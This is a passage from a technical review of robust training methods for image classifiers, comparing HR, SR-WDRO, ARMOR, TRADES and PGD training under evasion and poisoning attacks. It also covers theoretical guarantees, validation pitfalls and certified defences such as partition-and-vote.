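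With poisoning, HR's average and its worst trial (27.1%) matched those of total variation DRO, and with no attack, its error matched that of KL DRO. Validation had probably switched off the allowances that did not help, which turns HR into those simpler methods. With a small sample and evasion, HR led PGD by only 0.8 points. The full loss therefore helped mainly when evasion and poisoning were combined.

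### Training loss as a bound on test loss

Bennouna and colleagues report that, under the combined attacks, HR's training loss was with high probability an upper bound on the attacked test loss, which was not true of any other method. With poisoning alone, the bound held when α was roughly equal to or larger than the true share of false labels. They say the bound also held in the overfitting experiment, which had no false labels.

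The theorem can't explain these results, because at these settings the ambiguity set does not contain the attacked test images. The evidence that the bound is reliable is also limited, because even if it had held in all ten trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The test losses came from PGD attacks, so the real worst-case losses may be higher.

False labels also make the bound easier to satisfy. Suppose a network has learned the true pattern, gives the right class a probability of 0.9 on every image and splits the rest evenly among the other classes. Its loss on clean test images is 0.105. On a training set with a tenth of the labels flipped, its ordinary training loss is 0.54, because it gives the false labels a low probability. A method that only stops the network from memorising false labels will therefore tend to overestimate the test loss, so the result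 without false labels is more informative.

### How the design affects the comparison

The attacks were mild. The label flips were random, not chosen by an adversary. The Euclidean radius of 0.1 is a fifth of the 0.5 that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues used, and a perturbation of that size changes a typical pixel value by less than half a level out of 255. Bennouna and colleagues explain that a larger radius caused catastrophic overfitting when they combined it with poisoning and a small sample. That is a good reason for the choice, but the results may not hold against stronger attacks.

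PGD's step size was 0.2, twice the radius of the ball, so every step either ended on the ball's surface or was projected back to it. The loss may be nearly linear within such a small ball, in which case the best perturbation is on the surface and PGD will find it. Where the loss curves more, steps this large can jump back and forth across the best perturbation.

Bennouna and colleagues also chose among more settings for HR (64) than for PGD with partition-and-vote (12), TRADES (eight) or PGD (four). Choosing on validation data and testing on separate images is sound, but more settings give more chances of a lucky training run. They held out 30% of the training data for validation, which is 3,750 images when the sample is small, so each measured error rate would have a sampling error of about 0.8 points. If all the settings were equally good and random differences between runs had a standard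 deviation of one point, picking the best of 64 runs would lower the expected test error by about 1.8 points, and picking the best of four by about 0.8. On these assumptions, luck could explain roughly a quarter of HR's lead under the combined attacks.

A more serious problem is that PGD ran without early stopping. Bennouna and colleagues trained every network in the main comparison for 300 epochs because using a quarter of the data gives fewer updates per epoch. But long runs cause adversarial training to overfit, and they already had a validation set they could have used to choose an earlier epoch. Early stopping put PGD ahead of HR in the overfitting experiment, and it might also have reduced HR's lead in the main comparison.

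Two of the baselines also look weak. TRADES was only 2.6 points better than ordinary training under evasion, although it is usually competitive with PGD. Ordinary training had a clean error of 9.4%, compared with 6.9% in the later experiments by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues. Holding out 30% of the data may account for some of this difference. Either way, HR's 0.4-point advantage on clean data is smaller than the gain a better training recipe can achieve.

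### A repeat by another group

*Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* independently tests HR as one of the baselines for a competing loss. The experiments used the same 8/255 limit and 200 epochs, with three training runs for each method, and measured errors under ten steps of PGD.

| Data and network | Method | Lowest attacked test error | Attacked test error at the end |
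|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD | 47.1% | 54.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | HR | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | PGD | 44.4% | 51.2% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | HR | 47.6% | 51.6% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | PGD | 70.6% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | HR | 71.7% | 78.9% |

On CIFAR-10 with the smaller network, HR halved the rise in error, and it roughly halved the rise at limits of 6, 10 and 12 out of 255 as well. HR also reduced the rise with the wider network, but it ended slightly behind PGD because its best epoch was so much worse. On CIFAR-100, HR had almost no benefit. HR training took 9% longer per epoch than PGD, a little more than Bennouna and colleagues measured.

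TRADES did much better than in the original paper. Its final error was 48.9%, almost four points below HR's, and its clean accuracy was 82.7%, compared with 84.0% for HR. HR may not have had the best settings, since the experiments were designed to show the strengths of another loss, but the ranking of HR and TRADES depends on who runs the comparison.

### Stronger attacks

The same experiments tested the final CIFAR-10 networks with stronger attacks. Under PGD with 200 steps, HR's error was 54.7%, 2.4 points lower than PGD training's 57.1%. Under AutoAttack, HR's error was 58.0% and PGD training's was 58.4%, a difference within the variation between training runs.

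Accuracy is normally lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), for example, reports a CIFAR-10 network with an accuracy of 51.3% under 50 steps of PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack. This gap affects a comparison when it is larger for one method than for the other, as it is here, because that method then looks better under PGD than it is.

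Other methods that reweight training examples have had the same problem. GAIRAT, for example, gives more weight to examples that an attacker can easily push across the decision boundary. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, reduced its CIFAR-10 accuracy under PGD from 55% to 44% by multiplying the network's scores by a constant before computing the attack's gradient. Multiplying by a positive constant doesn't change the predicted class, but it changes the gradient. When a network spreads its probability over many wrong classes, the gradient pushes the image towards all of them. Larger scores concentrate the push on the wrong class with the highest score, making the attack more likely to change the prediction.

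*Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) found that GAIRAT and another method, MAIL, similarly beat plain adversarial training under PGD but did much worse under AutoAttack and other strong attacks. The paper suggests this is because these methods sharply reduce the influence of the less vulnerable examples. HR training also moves weight from easy examples to hard ones and discourages confident answers, so testing it with PGD alone may overstate its robustness.

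Testers could also measure robustness at more than one radius. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) evaluates robustness with ensembles of minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. Running one such search per image gives the error rate at every radius.

CIFAR-10 networks can be more robust than any of these HR or PGD networks. Hitaj and colleagues note that in 2021 GAIRAT scored 59% under AutoAttack when it trained on additional images with automatically generated labels. That is 17 points more than either HR or PGD achieved in the repeat experiments when trained at 8/255. Extra data seems to help much more than the choice between these two losses.

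### Why robustness can reduce clean accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that for some data a robust classifier has to be less accurate on clean inputs, however many training examples there are. Their example has two equally common classes, +1 and −1, and two kinds of feature. One strong feature equals the class with probability p and its negative otherwise. Many weak features each equal η times the class, for some small η, plus independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

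Suppose p = 0.95, η = 0.03 and there are 10,000 weak features. Their average has a mean of 0.03 in the right direction and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the correct class 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 moves this mean to 0.03 in the wrong direction, which makes a classifier that relies on the average wrong 99.9% of the time. The attacker can't change the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

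No classifier can combine the advantages of both. After the attack, an example of class +1 whose strong feature is correct has exactly the same distribution as a clean example of class −1 whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier can't tell them apart, so whatever it gains on the first kind it loses on the second. Clean examples with a wrong strong feature are less common by a factor of (1 − p)/p, or 1/19. The same argument applies with the classes exchanged, and examples whose strong feature is wrong only make the trade worse. Therefore

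attacked accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) × clean error

A classifier with a clean error of 1% can have an attacked accuracy of at most 19%, and reaching 95% attacked accuracy requires a clean error of at least 5%.

The result holds only if the attacker can reverse the weak features. If the shift is limited to 0.01, the average of the weak features still predicts the correct class 97.7% of the time, and the classifier that is most accurate on clean data is also more robust than one that uses only the strong feature.

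Real networks show a similar pattern. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that the more accurate ones were easier to fool. On the paper's fitted curve, the largest change to any pixel value in a successful attack falls from 0.046 to 0.016 as clean accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. This correlation doesn't prove that the conflict is unavoidable, because nobody had trained those networks to be both accurate and robust.

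*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the conflict is not inherent for typical image data, because images of different classes are far apart compared with the perturbations researchers usually allow. If any two possible examples of different classes are more than 2ε apart, a classifier can be perfect by giving each input the class of the nearest possible unperturbed example. A perturbation of at most ε leaves an image closer to its original than to any image of another class, so the answer stays correct. This argument does not apply to the two-feature example, because its classes overlap.

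Even if a perfect classifier exists, however, 50,000 images may be too few for any training method to find it. Schmidt and colleagues proved that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one. Both sides can therefore be right about current networks, because the clean accuracy these networks lose may be recoverable in principle but not with the available data. The result on MNIST digits is consistent with the argument about distance, since adversarial training reduced clean accuracy there by only 0.4 points.

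### TRADES and the two parts of attacked error

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned the conflict into a training method, TRADES. They split the attacked error rate into two parts:

attacked error = clean error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly but that a permitted perturbation can push across the decision boundary. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, ordinary training had a clean error of 6.9% and a boundary error of 92.9% under AutoAttack. Adversarial training raised the clean error to 9.9% but reduced the boundary error to 39.8%.

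Adversarial training has no separate control for the two parts. The TRADES loss has one:

loss on the clean image + β × largest KL divergence between the network's answers on the clean and perturbed images

The first term favours clean accuracy, and the second favours giving the same answer under perturbation, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose a two-class network gives the right class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 after the worst perturbation. Its first term is 0.105 and its divergence is 0.226. A less confident network that gives the right class 0.6 in both cases has a first term of 0.511 and no divergence. Bennouna and colleagues tried two values of β, 1 and 6. With β = 1, the losses are 0.33 and 0.51, so training favours the first network. With β = 6, they are 1.46 and 0.51, so it favours the second.

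Zhang and colleagues derive the method from differentiable upper bounds on the clean and boundary errors, which they prove are the tightest that hold for every distribution and classifier. These bounds relate a smooth loss to an error rate under the same distribution. They do not account for sampling error or poisoning, so they are not a population certificate. The method won the final round of an adversarial vision competition at NeurIPS 2018.

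*THAT* (2021) points out a weakness when there are many classes. Classes with probabilities near zero hardly affect the answer, yet they account for most of the second term.

### What too much protection costs

The repeat experiments in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* also cover training against a larger N than the attacker uses. CIFAR-10 networks were trained with three limits, and all of them were tested with AutoAttack at 8/255.

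| Training limit | PGD, clean accuracy | PGD, attacked accuracy | HR, clean accuracy | HR, attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 84.8% | 41.6% | 84.0% | 42.0% |
| 10/255 | 82.3% | 43.2% | 80.9% | 44.1% |
| 12/255 | 79.6% | 44.5% | 76.7% | 45.5% |

Raising the limit from 8 to 12 made the PGD networks 2.9 points more accurate under attack but 5.2 points less accurate on clean images. The HR networks gained 3.5 points under attack and lost 7.3 on clean images. The theorem requires N to be larger than the evader's real set, so a margin that satisfies it lowers clean accuracy.

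It is fairer to compare the methods at equal clean accuracy. HR trained at 8/255 had a clean accuracy of 84.0% and an attacked accuracy of 42.0%. Linear interpolation between the PGD networks trained at 8/255 and 10/255 gives an attacked accuracy of about 42.1% at the same clean accuracy. At a clean accuracy of 80.9%, interpolation gives PGD 43.8%, compared with HR's 44.1%. On these networks, then, slightly increasing the limit in ordinary PGD training could provide nearly all of HR's robustness. The experiment had no poisoning, which is where HR's advantage was largest.

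A large r also lowers clean accuracy. With the paper's own loss, which uses the same KL step as HR, raising the allowance for statistical error from 0 to 0.2 reduced overfitting but lowered clean accuracy from 84.8% to 80.4%.

Setting α too high makes the network underconfident. With the exact total variation loss and ten classes, the best constant probability for the right class is 0.9 at α = 0.1 and 0.8 at α = 0.2. If every label is correct, a network that assigns 0.8 to the right class has a loss of 0.22 on every image, even though it classifies them all correctly. The error rate rises only when the network also stops learning real distinctions between classes, for example because the corruption step has removed all the weight from easy examples.

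### Choosing settings when the attack is unknown

The theorem assumes the trainer knows an upper limit on α and N, but this limit is usually unknown. The documentation of the HR software, *Holistic Robust Neural Networks*, uses α = 0.05, r = 0.1 and ε = 0.5 in its example. It describes what each setting controls but does not derive these values from an attack.

Theory gives little practical help in choosing r. For a single network fixed in advance, the earlier estimate of 3/n gives 0.00024 for 12,500 images. The smallest positive value in the experiments, 0.05, is about 200 times as large, and the values the theorem requires for images are many orders of magnitude larger. In practice, the trainer tunes r like the strength of any other regulariser.

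Bennouna and colleagues chose all three settings by validation, using images from the same training set that they had poisoned. With random flips this works better than one might expect. Let a share α₀ of the labels be false, with each false label equally likely to be any of the nine wrong classes, and let e be the network's true error rate. If its mistakes are unrelated to the false labels, then

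validation error = α₀ + e × (1 − 10α₀/9)

With α₀ = 0.1, a true error of 25% is measured as 32.2%, and one of 30% as 36.7%. All the measured rates are too high, but they rank the networks correctly, apart from chance differences, so validation can find a good α without verified labels.

A poisoner can reverse the ranking. Suppose a tenth of the pictures, in both the training and the validation part, carry a backdoor patch and the attacker's chosen label. Two networks both misclassify 25% of the other pictures. One has learned to give patched pictures the attacker's label, so its validation error is 22.5%. The other classifies the patched pictures correctly, so its validation error is 32.5%. The trainer would pick the compromised network. Even with the patch on only 1% of the pictures, that network's validation error would be one percentage point lower. HR validation would tend to switch α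 off, since any setting that resists the attack would have a higher validation error.

With a thousand verified images, a trainer can measure a true error rate of 37% to within about three points. But a backdoored network behaves normally on images without the patch, so even perfectly labeled images will not reveal the backdoor unless some of them contain the patch.

For evasion, validation on clean data does not help in choosing ε, because the attack comes after training and the training set contains no trace of it. Clean accuracy usually falls as ε rises, so a trainer who selects for it will tend to choose a small ε or none. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, some networks trained with single-step attacks kept a high clean accuracy even as their accuracy under attack fell to almost zero.

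The trainer can instead attack the validation images, but then has to decide how strong the attack should be. Bennouna and colleagues describe HR as adjusting automatically to whatever corruption is present, which is plausible for random label flips. For evasion, however, the training data were the same with and without an attack, so the trainer would have to know in advance that an attack was coming to prepare for it only in that case. Setting ε therefore means deciding which attackers matter and how much clean accuracy to give up to stop them.

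### When one defence weakens another

The main comparison by Bennouna and colleagues suggests that defending a network against either evasion or poisoning can leave it more exposed to the other. Under evasion alone, ordinary training had an error of 35.4%, and two poisoning defences, partition-and-vote and total variation DRO, raised it to 39.2% and 40.8%. Under poisoning alone, two evasion defences, PGD training and TRADES, raised the error from 28.8% to 30.1% and 32.6%.

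Partition-and-vote loses accuracy probably because each network is trained on fewer images. PGD training may also have a problem with false labels because it trains the network to give the recorded label throughout a ball around each image, so a false label spreads the mistake beyond a single point.

The comparison did not isolate these effects, because part of the damage may come from how the settings were selected. Bennouna and colleagues included zero among the values they tried for α in total variation DRO and for ε in PGD. Selecting zero would have removed the harmful allowance and matched ordinary training. Validation didn't do this, which suggests a poor choice of setting, perhaps because the selection used losses instead of error rates.

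The conflict was also smaller when both attacks took place. With all three problems present, PGD alone reduced the error from 52.2% to 40.6% despite the false labels, while total variation DRO reduced it only to 50.6%. Adding partition-and-vote to PGD raised the error to 45.2%, but adding HR's allowances lowered it below the error of PGD alone. A defence against poisoning need not weaken a defence against evasion, as long as it does not use up scarce data.

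Defenses against different kinds of evasion can also conflict. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) reports results for a network trained against perturbations of limited Euclidean distance and for others also trained against spatial distortions, which shift parts of the image slightly.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Euclidean attack | Spatial attack | Per-pixel attack |
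|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean only | 91.2% | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% |
| Worse of Euclidean and spatial | 86.2% | 58.7% | 57.2% | 11.2% |
| Euclidean only, with an added regulariser | 89.4% | 69.8% | 48.2% | 34.0% |

Training on whichever of the two attacks was worse for each image gave good protection against spatial distortions, but it lowered clean accuracy by five points and accuracy under Euclidean attacks by 11. Accuracy under a per-pixel attack that neither network had trained on fell by more than half. The regulariser did better on most measures. It raised accuracy under spatial distortions from 2.1% to 48.2% without training on such distortions, lowered clean accuracy by less than two points and kept the protection against Euclidean attacks. For a trainer who doesn't know which attack to expect, this kind of general regularisation may give more protection for the clean accuracy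 lost than enlarging N to include every attack on a list.

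## Later losses built from other distances

Later losses keep HR's idea of a worst case over nearby distributions but measure "nearby" differently.

### An average limit on movement, followed by a KL step

*Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, whose bound and repeat of the HR experiments came up earlier, proposes Statistically Robust Wasserstein DRO (SR-WDRO). It replaces HR's corruption step with a Wasserstein ball and leaves the sampling step alone:

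U = { D″ : some D′ has W_p(D_n, D′) ≤ ε and KL(D′, D″) ≤ r }

Here W_p is the p-th root of the lowest average of distance^p, so W_1 is the lowest average distance. Because the limit applies only to average movement, the SR-WDRO set contains the HR set with α = 0 and the same ε and r. Its exact loss is therefore never lower than the HR loss.

The theorem covers an evader who moves each test input by at most ε, provided that the trainer uses a radius of ε + σ for some σ above zero. The perturbed test loss is then at most the SR-WDRO training loss, for all θ at once, with probability at least

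1 − (4/δ)^m × e^(−rn), where δ = (σ / (diameter + 1))^p

The diameter is the largest distance between two possible examples. Because m is again the covering number, the guarantee is unattainable for images even if their intrinsic dimension is low.

HR needs one margin for distance and another for the share of false examples, but here σ covers both. For example, with p = 1, a diameter of 1 and σ = 0.02, δ is 0.01. If 99% of the mass moves by at most 0.01 and the rest moves anywhere, the average movement is at most 0.02. The proof then applies the evader's perturbations before the KL step, as in the HR proof, and adds the two distances.

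### When the trainer and the attacker reach an equilibrium

The same paper treats training as a game in which the trainer picks θ and the attacker picks a distribution from U. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the trainer first chooses the θ with the lowest worst-case loss, and the attacker then picks the distribution in U that maximizes the loss for that θ. Such an equilibrium exists if θ ranges over a closed and bounded set and the loss is non-negative and suitably continuous and grows slowly enough with distance. Neural networks with bounded parameters meet these conditions.

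To guarantee a Nash equilibrium, the saddle point from the analysis of robust overfitting, the paper's theorem also assumes that the loss is convex in θ, which rules out most neural networks. To see why convexity matters, suppose the trainer can choose between only two networks. Attack A gives the first a loss of 1 and the second a loss of 0, and attack B does the reverse. A trainer who moves first faces a loss of 1 with either network. An attacker who moves first can do no better than mix the attacks equally, for a loss of 0.5. The order of moves changes the loss, so there is no Nash equilibrium. The Stackelberg version is the relevant one for a certificate because the evader sees the finished network. But its theorem only establishes that a best θ exists, and gradient training may not find it.

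### How the training works

The exact loss has a dual formula, but it is intractable for neural networks. The algorithm approximates it by adding HR's weighting step to UDR, a Wasserstein training method that Bui and colleagues published in 2022. Each update has four steps:

1. Start each image at a random point within ε of the original and take ten gradient steps. After each step, pull the image back towards the original with a strength set by a price λ.
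2. Compare the average movement in the batch with ε. Raise λ if the images moved too far and lower it if they moved too little.
3. Find the weights that give the highest average loss, subject to the KL limit r.
4. Update θ using the weighted losses.

Unlike PGD, the search can move an image outside the ε-ball if the gain in loss outweighs the penalty. The third step distributes weight only among the perturbed images in the batch, so the computed loss may be lower than the exact worst-case loss, as with HR's code.

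### How it compares with HR

The repeat of the HR experiments on CIFAR-10 came from this paper's main comparison, which set r = 0.1 for SR-WDRO. These are the average results for the smaller network at 8/255, with AutoAttack applied to the final networks:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Lowest error under PGD | Final error under PGD | Final error under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 84.8% | 47.1% | 54.8% | 58.4% |
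| UDR | 83.9% | 46.8% | 53.4% | 57.2% |
| HR | 84.0% | 48.8% | 52.7% | 58.0% |
| SR-WDRO | 83.3% | 48.1% | 51.4% | 55.9% |
| TRADES | 82.7% | 46.5% | 48.9% | not given |

SR-WDRO beat HR by 1.3 points under PGD and 2.1 points under AutoAttack. With a wider network, its final PGD error was 48.7%, compared with 51.6% for HR. On CIFAR-100, it was 76.9%, compared with 78.9% for HR.

SR-WDRO also outperforms PGD training at equal clean accuracy, where HR kept only a slight advantage. SR-WDRO reached 44.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 42.5% for PGD at the same clean accuracy, estimated by interpolating between networks trained at 8/255 and 10/255. SR-WDRO took 13% longer to train than PGD, and nearly all of the extra time was due to UDR's search rather than the KL step.

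Two baselines weaken the case for SR-WDRO. TRADES had a lower error under PGD than SR-WDRO, both at its best epoch and at the end of training, though its clean accuracy was 0.6 points lower. When stopped at its best epoch, PGD training had an error of 47.1%, more than four points below that of the final SR-WDRO network.

The main comparison also trained and attacked at the same radius, so σ was zero and the theorem did not apply. Further tests attacked the same networks at 6/255 and 4/255, which left a margin between the training and attack radii. SR-WDRO still led under AutoAttack, but its lead over PGD training shrank from 2.4 points at 8/255 to 0.6 at 4/255.

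### What a Wasserstein radius can absorb of poisoning

SR-WDRO has no separate allowance for poisoning, and the paper reports no poisoning experiments. In principle, though, a large enough radius covers some of it. Changing a share α of the mass moves a distribution by at most

W_p ≤ diameter × α^(1/p)

Suppose the poisoner replaces images but keeps the mix of labels, and distance is the largest change to any pixel value, so the diameter is 1. A radius of 8/255 then covers the replacement of up to 3.1% of the images with p = 1, but only 0.1% with p = 2. At either limit, none of the radius is left for evasion.

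Although the method very heavily penalizes changing a label, the set can often reach the clean distribution from falsely labeled data without changing any labels. Suppose half the signs are stop signs and half are speed-limit signs, and the poisoner relabels 1% of the data, all typical stop signs, as speed-limit signs. The Wasserstein step can turn those images into genuine speed-limit signs, at an average distance of at most 0.01. Stop signs then make up 49% of the data instead of 50%, and the KL step can correct this with an r of about 0.0002.

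To cover a tenth of the images being false as well as evasion at 8/255, the radius must be about 33/255, which also lets the attacker move every image by that much. Accuracy is already low at much smaller radii. When SR-WDRO was trained and attacked at 12/255, its final accuracy was only 39%. HR and outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO avoid this problem by accounting for the share of false data separately from the radius.

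In practice, the training algorithm doesn't search for such distant moves. It starts within 8/255 of each original pixel value and takes ten steps of 2/255, so it can change a value by at most 28/255, which is too little to turn a stop sign into a speed-limit sign.

### One budget for reweighting and movement

HR and SR-WDRO set separate limits for movement and reweighting. Birrell and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences*, charge both to one budget:

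cost of reaching D″ = min over D′ of { KL(D′, D_n) + transport cost from D′ to D″ }

The attacker first reweights the training examples and then moves them. The ambiguity set contains every distribution the attacker can reach this way at a total cost of at most r. Other divergences can replace the KL divergence. Birrell and Ebrahimi call the resulting training methods ARMOR.

To compute the worst loss, put a price λ on the total cost. For given weights, moving each example in the most damaging way gives the penalised surrogate φ_λ from the method of Sinha and colleagues. The best weights are then proportional to exp(φ_λ/λ), and the worst loss is

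min over λ > 0 of { λr + λ × log( average of exp(φ_λ/λ) under D_n ) }

If movement within N is free and all other movement is forbidden, φ_λ is the ordinary perturbed loss. The ten perturbed losses in the earlier HR example average 0.90, and the formula gives 1.17 for them at r = 0.05. The best λ is about 2.9, and the hardest example's weight rises from 10% to 20%. HR with α = 0 gave 1.20, which is slightly higher because ARMOR reverses the arguments of the KL divergence and so can't add examples that the sample lacks.

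The reversed order helps against poisoning in one way, which is that the reweighting can remove examples completely. If a share α of the examples is false, the distribution without them is within a KL divergence of −log(1 − α) of the full sample, or 0.105 at α = 0.1. What remains is the clean sample if the poisoner only added examples, but any genuine examples it replaced are still missing, which matters if it chose them deliberately. Having the clean sample in the set helps the bound, but not necessarily the training. The worst-case weights rise with the loss, so an image with a false label may get more weight than before.

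Some of the other divergences give no weight to examples whose loss is below a threshold. The threshold changes during training, so an example that the network has learned can regain weight if its loss rises.

### What reweighting adds in the experiments

Birrell and Ebrahimi added the reweighting to three existing methods: UDR, TRADES, and MART, which gives more emphasis to images that the network classifies poorly. They left each method's transport cost unchanged, so comparing each method with and without ARMOR isolates the effect of the weights. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10:

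| Method | Clean, without ARMOR | Clean, with ARMOR | AutoAttack, without ARMOR | AutoAttack, with ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDR | 81.7% | 80.3% | 48.4% | 48.6% |
| TRADES | 80.8% | 80.8% | 49.1% | 51.8% |
| MART | 81.9% | 81.0% | 48.2% | 50.6% |

The gain for TRADES is the most impressive because clean accuracy did not fall. However, Birrell and Ebrahimi took the figures for plain TRADES and MART from the UDR paper, so differences in training could explain part of the gains. They ran plain UDR themselves, and it gained only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 while losing 1.4 points in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, UDR gained 1.9 points under AutoAttack and lost 3.0 on clean images.

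The reweighting adds at most two parameters to the millions that training already adjusts, so it should take little extra time. The benchmark tests covered only evasion.

### The 2026 guarantees

Birrell and Shen extended their sampling bounds to these combined sets in March 2026. For a loss between 0 and β, the difference between the lowest worst-case losses on the sample and on the population now satisfies

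Pr( difference ≥ R + t ) ≤ e^(−2nt²/β²) + e^(−2nt²/(βC)²) + sum over classes of e^(−2n(p_y − p_0)²)

where p_y is the share of class y in the population and p_0 is any positive number below the smallest of these shares. The term R depends on the complexity of the set of networks. With suitable settings it shrinks like √(log n / n), slightly more slowly than the 1/√n of their bound without reweighting. As in that bound, the size r of the ambiguity set plays no part.

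The theorem assumes a classification task, independent genuine examples, and a loss that changes at a limited rate with the input. It also assumes a finite penalty for moving any image to any other with the same label. This last assumption excludes the hard limit N of ordinary adversarial training, which the simpler theorem without reweighting covers.

The class shares matter because labels can't change. If the worst possible input is labeled "stop sign", only stop signs in the sample can be moved to it. A sample with too few stop signs therefore makes the worst case look better than it is, and the last term bounds the chance of drawing such a sample.

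The constant C can make the bound very weak. For the KL divergence, C is at least e^c/p_0, where c is the highest cost of moving one image. With ten equal classes, p_0 = 0.09 and c = 1, C is about 30. For β = 1, n = 50,000 and t = 0.1, the second term alone is then 0.33.

Lowering c reduces C but lets an attacker with budget r move a larger share of the images, r/c, anywhere within their class. With r = 0.05 and c = 1, that share is 5%. Cutting it to 1% requires c = 5, which raises C to about 1,650. And R, like the complexity term in the simpler bound, is far too large for networks with a million parameters.

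A companion theorem shows that if training brings the network's worst-case loss on the sample close to the minimum, its worst-case loss on the population is also close to the lowest possible, up to similar error terms. This condition is hard to check for a deep network.

### Attackers who choose a distribution instead of a point

The losses so far let an evader pick the exact perturbed image. Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, give each clean example x a family U(x) of distributions instead. The attacker picks one distribution from the family, and chance picks the image:

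loss of h = average over (x, y) of max { Pr( h(z) ≠ y ) when z comes from u : u in U(x) }

Suppose the family for one photograph has two members, and a classifier h errs on 10% of the images drawn from the first and 30% of those drawn from the second. The loss on this photograph is the larger rate, 0.3. An attacker who could choose the image exactly would raise the loss to 1. If every member of the family is a single point, the definition reduces to the ordinary error rate under attack.

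The motivation is that many defences weaken an attack before it reaches the classifier, by adding noise or rounding pixel values. Limiting the attacker also makes learning easier. Ahmadi and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Montasser and colleagues that, for some simple sets of classifiers, no method reliably chooses a robust one when the perturbations are unrestricted.

Their own theorem covers two-class problems in which each family has at most k distributions. The trainer draws n clean examples and then m perturbed copies from each distribution in each family. With probability at least 1 − η, the loss on this training set is within t of the population loss for every classifier in the set if, up to constants,

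m ≥ log(1/t)/t² and n ≥ ( V × log(mk/t) + log(1/η) ) / t²

V is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the classifiers can label in every possible way. The formulas depend on the number of distributions only through a logarithm and do not require a cover of the space of examples. For linear classifiers on CIFAR-10 images, V is 3,073. With t = 0.1 and k = 10, the formulas give about 230 copies per distribution and three million clean examples, ignoring constants. For a network with a million parameters, V is typically at least a million, so the number of examples rises to about a billion.

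The family need not be finite if a few representatives come close to all its members. Gaussian noise is the main example. Suppose the classifier adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to each pixel value, and the evader first moves the image by a Euclidean distance of 0.1. The total variation distance between the noisy clean image and the noisy attacked one is then 0.16. A classifier that errs on 10% of noisy clean images therefore errs on at most 26% of noisy attacked ones, and the trainer doesn't have to search for the attack. At a distance of 0.5 the increase could be 68 percentage points, so the method suits small perturbations. The version published at AISTATS in 2025, *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, presents the resulting sample bounds for randomised smoothing as an application of the loss.

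Ahmadi and colleagues also show how to turn a randomised classifier into a deterministic one that keeps its robustness, and they test this conversion in experiments. Their theory does not account for poisoning.

The next table compares these losses with HR and the penalised method of Sinha and colleagues.

| Loss | Threats covered | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Training cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
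| Penalised Wasserstein | Evasion, limited on average | Upper bound on worst-case loss, with an error of about √(d/n) for d parameters | Genuine data; smooth, bounded loss | Twice that of PGD on CIFAR-10 | Beat PGD training on MNIST but not in a later CIFAR-10 test |
| HR | Evasion, poisoning and statistical error | Upper bound for every θ, out of reach for images | Known limits on both attacks; bounded loss | 3% to 9% above PGD, but over four times as much on MNIST | Best under combined attacks; level with PGD under AutoAttack |
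| SR-WDRO | Evasion and statistical error | Same form as HR | Genuine data; bounded set of examples | 13% above PGD | 2.4 points above PGD under AutoAttack; behind TRADES under PGD |
| ARMOR | Evasion, with reweighting | Best sample and population losses converge | Genuine data; finite transport costs; loss with a limited rate of change | At most two extra numbers to fit | Gains of 0.2 to 2.7 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 |
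| Distributional adversarial loss | Evasion through a family of distributions | Sample and population losses close for every classifier | Genuine data; two classes; finite VC dimension | m × k perturbed copies per example | Mainly theory; experiments on removing randomness |

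## Certificates for single predictions

The losses described so far bound an average. Per-prediction certificates instead protect the classifier's answer on one image at a time.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) uses two test images to show the difference between certifying single predictions and certifying accuracy over a whole test set. An attacker has enough false training examples to make the classifier misclassify either image, but not both at once. Neither prediction has a certificate, yet accuracy on the two images can't fall below 50%. The paper also measures the difference on CIFAR-10, for an attacker who adds or removes a single training example. The classifier was right on 70.2% of the test images without an attack. It had certificates for 67.9%, while its accuracy over the whole test set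 couldn't fall below 68.8%.

A certificate proves that the classifier's answer stays the same, whether or not that answer is right. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the answer is both correct and certified.

### Splitting the training set and taking a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits the influence of each training example by using it to train only one of k networks. A hash function turns each example into a number, which in the experiments is the sum of its pixel values. The remainder after dividing that number by k determines which of k parts the example joins. Each network trains on one part, and the k networks vote on every new image. An example's part depends only on the example itself, so an attacker who adds or removes one example changes only one part, and therefore at most one vote.

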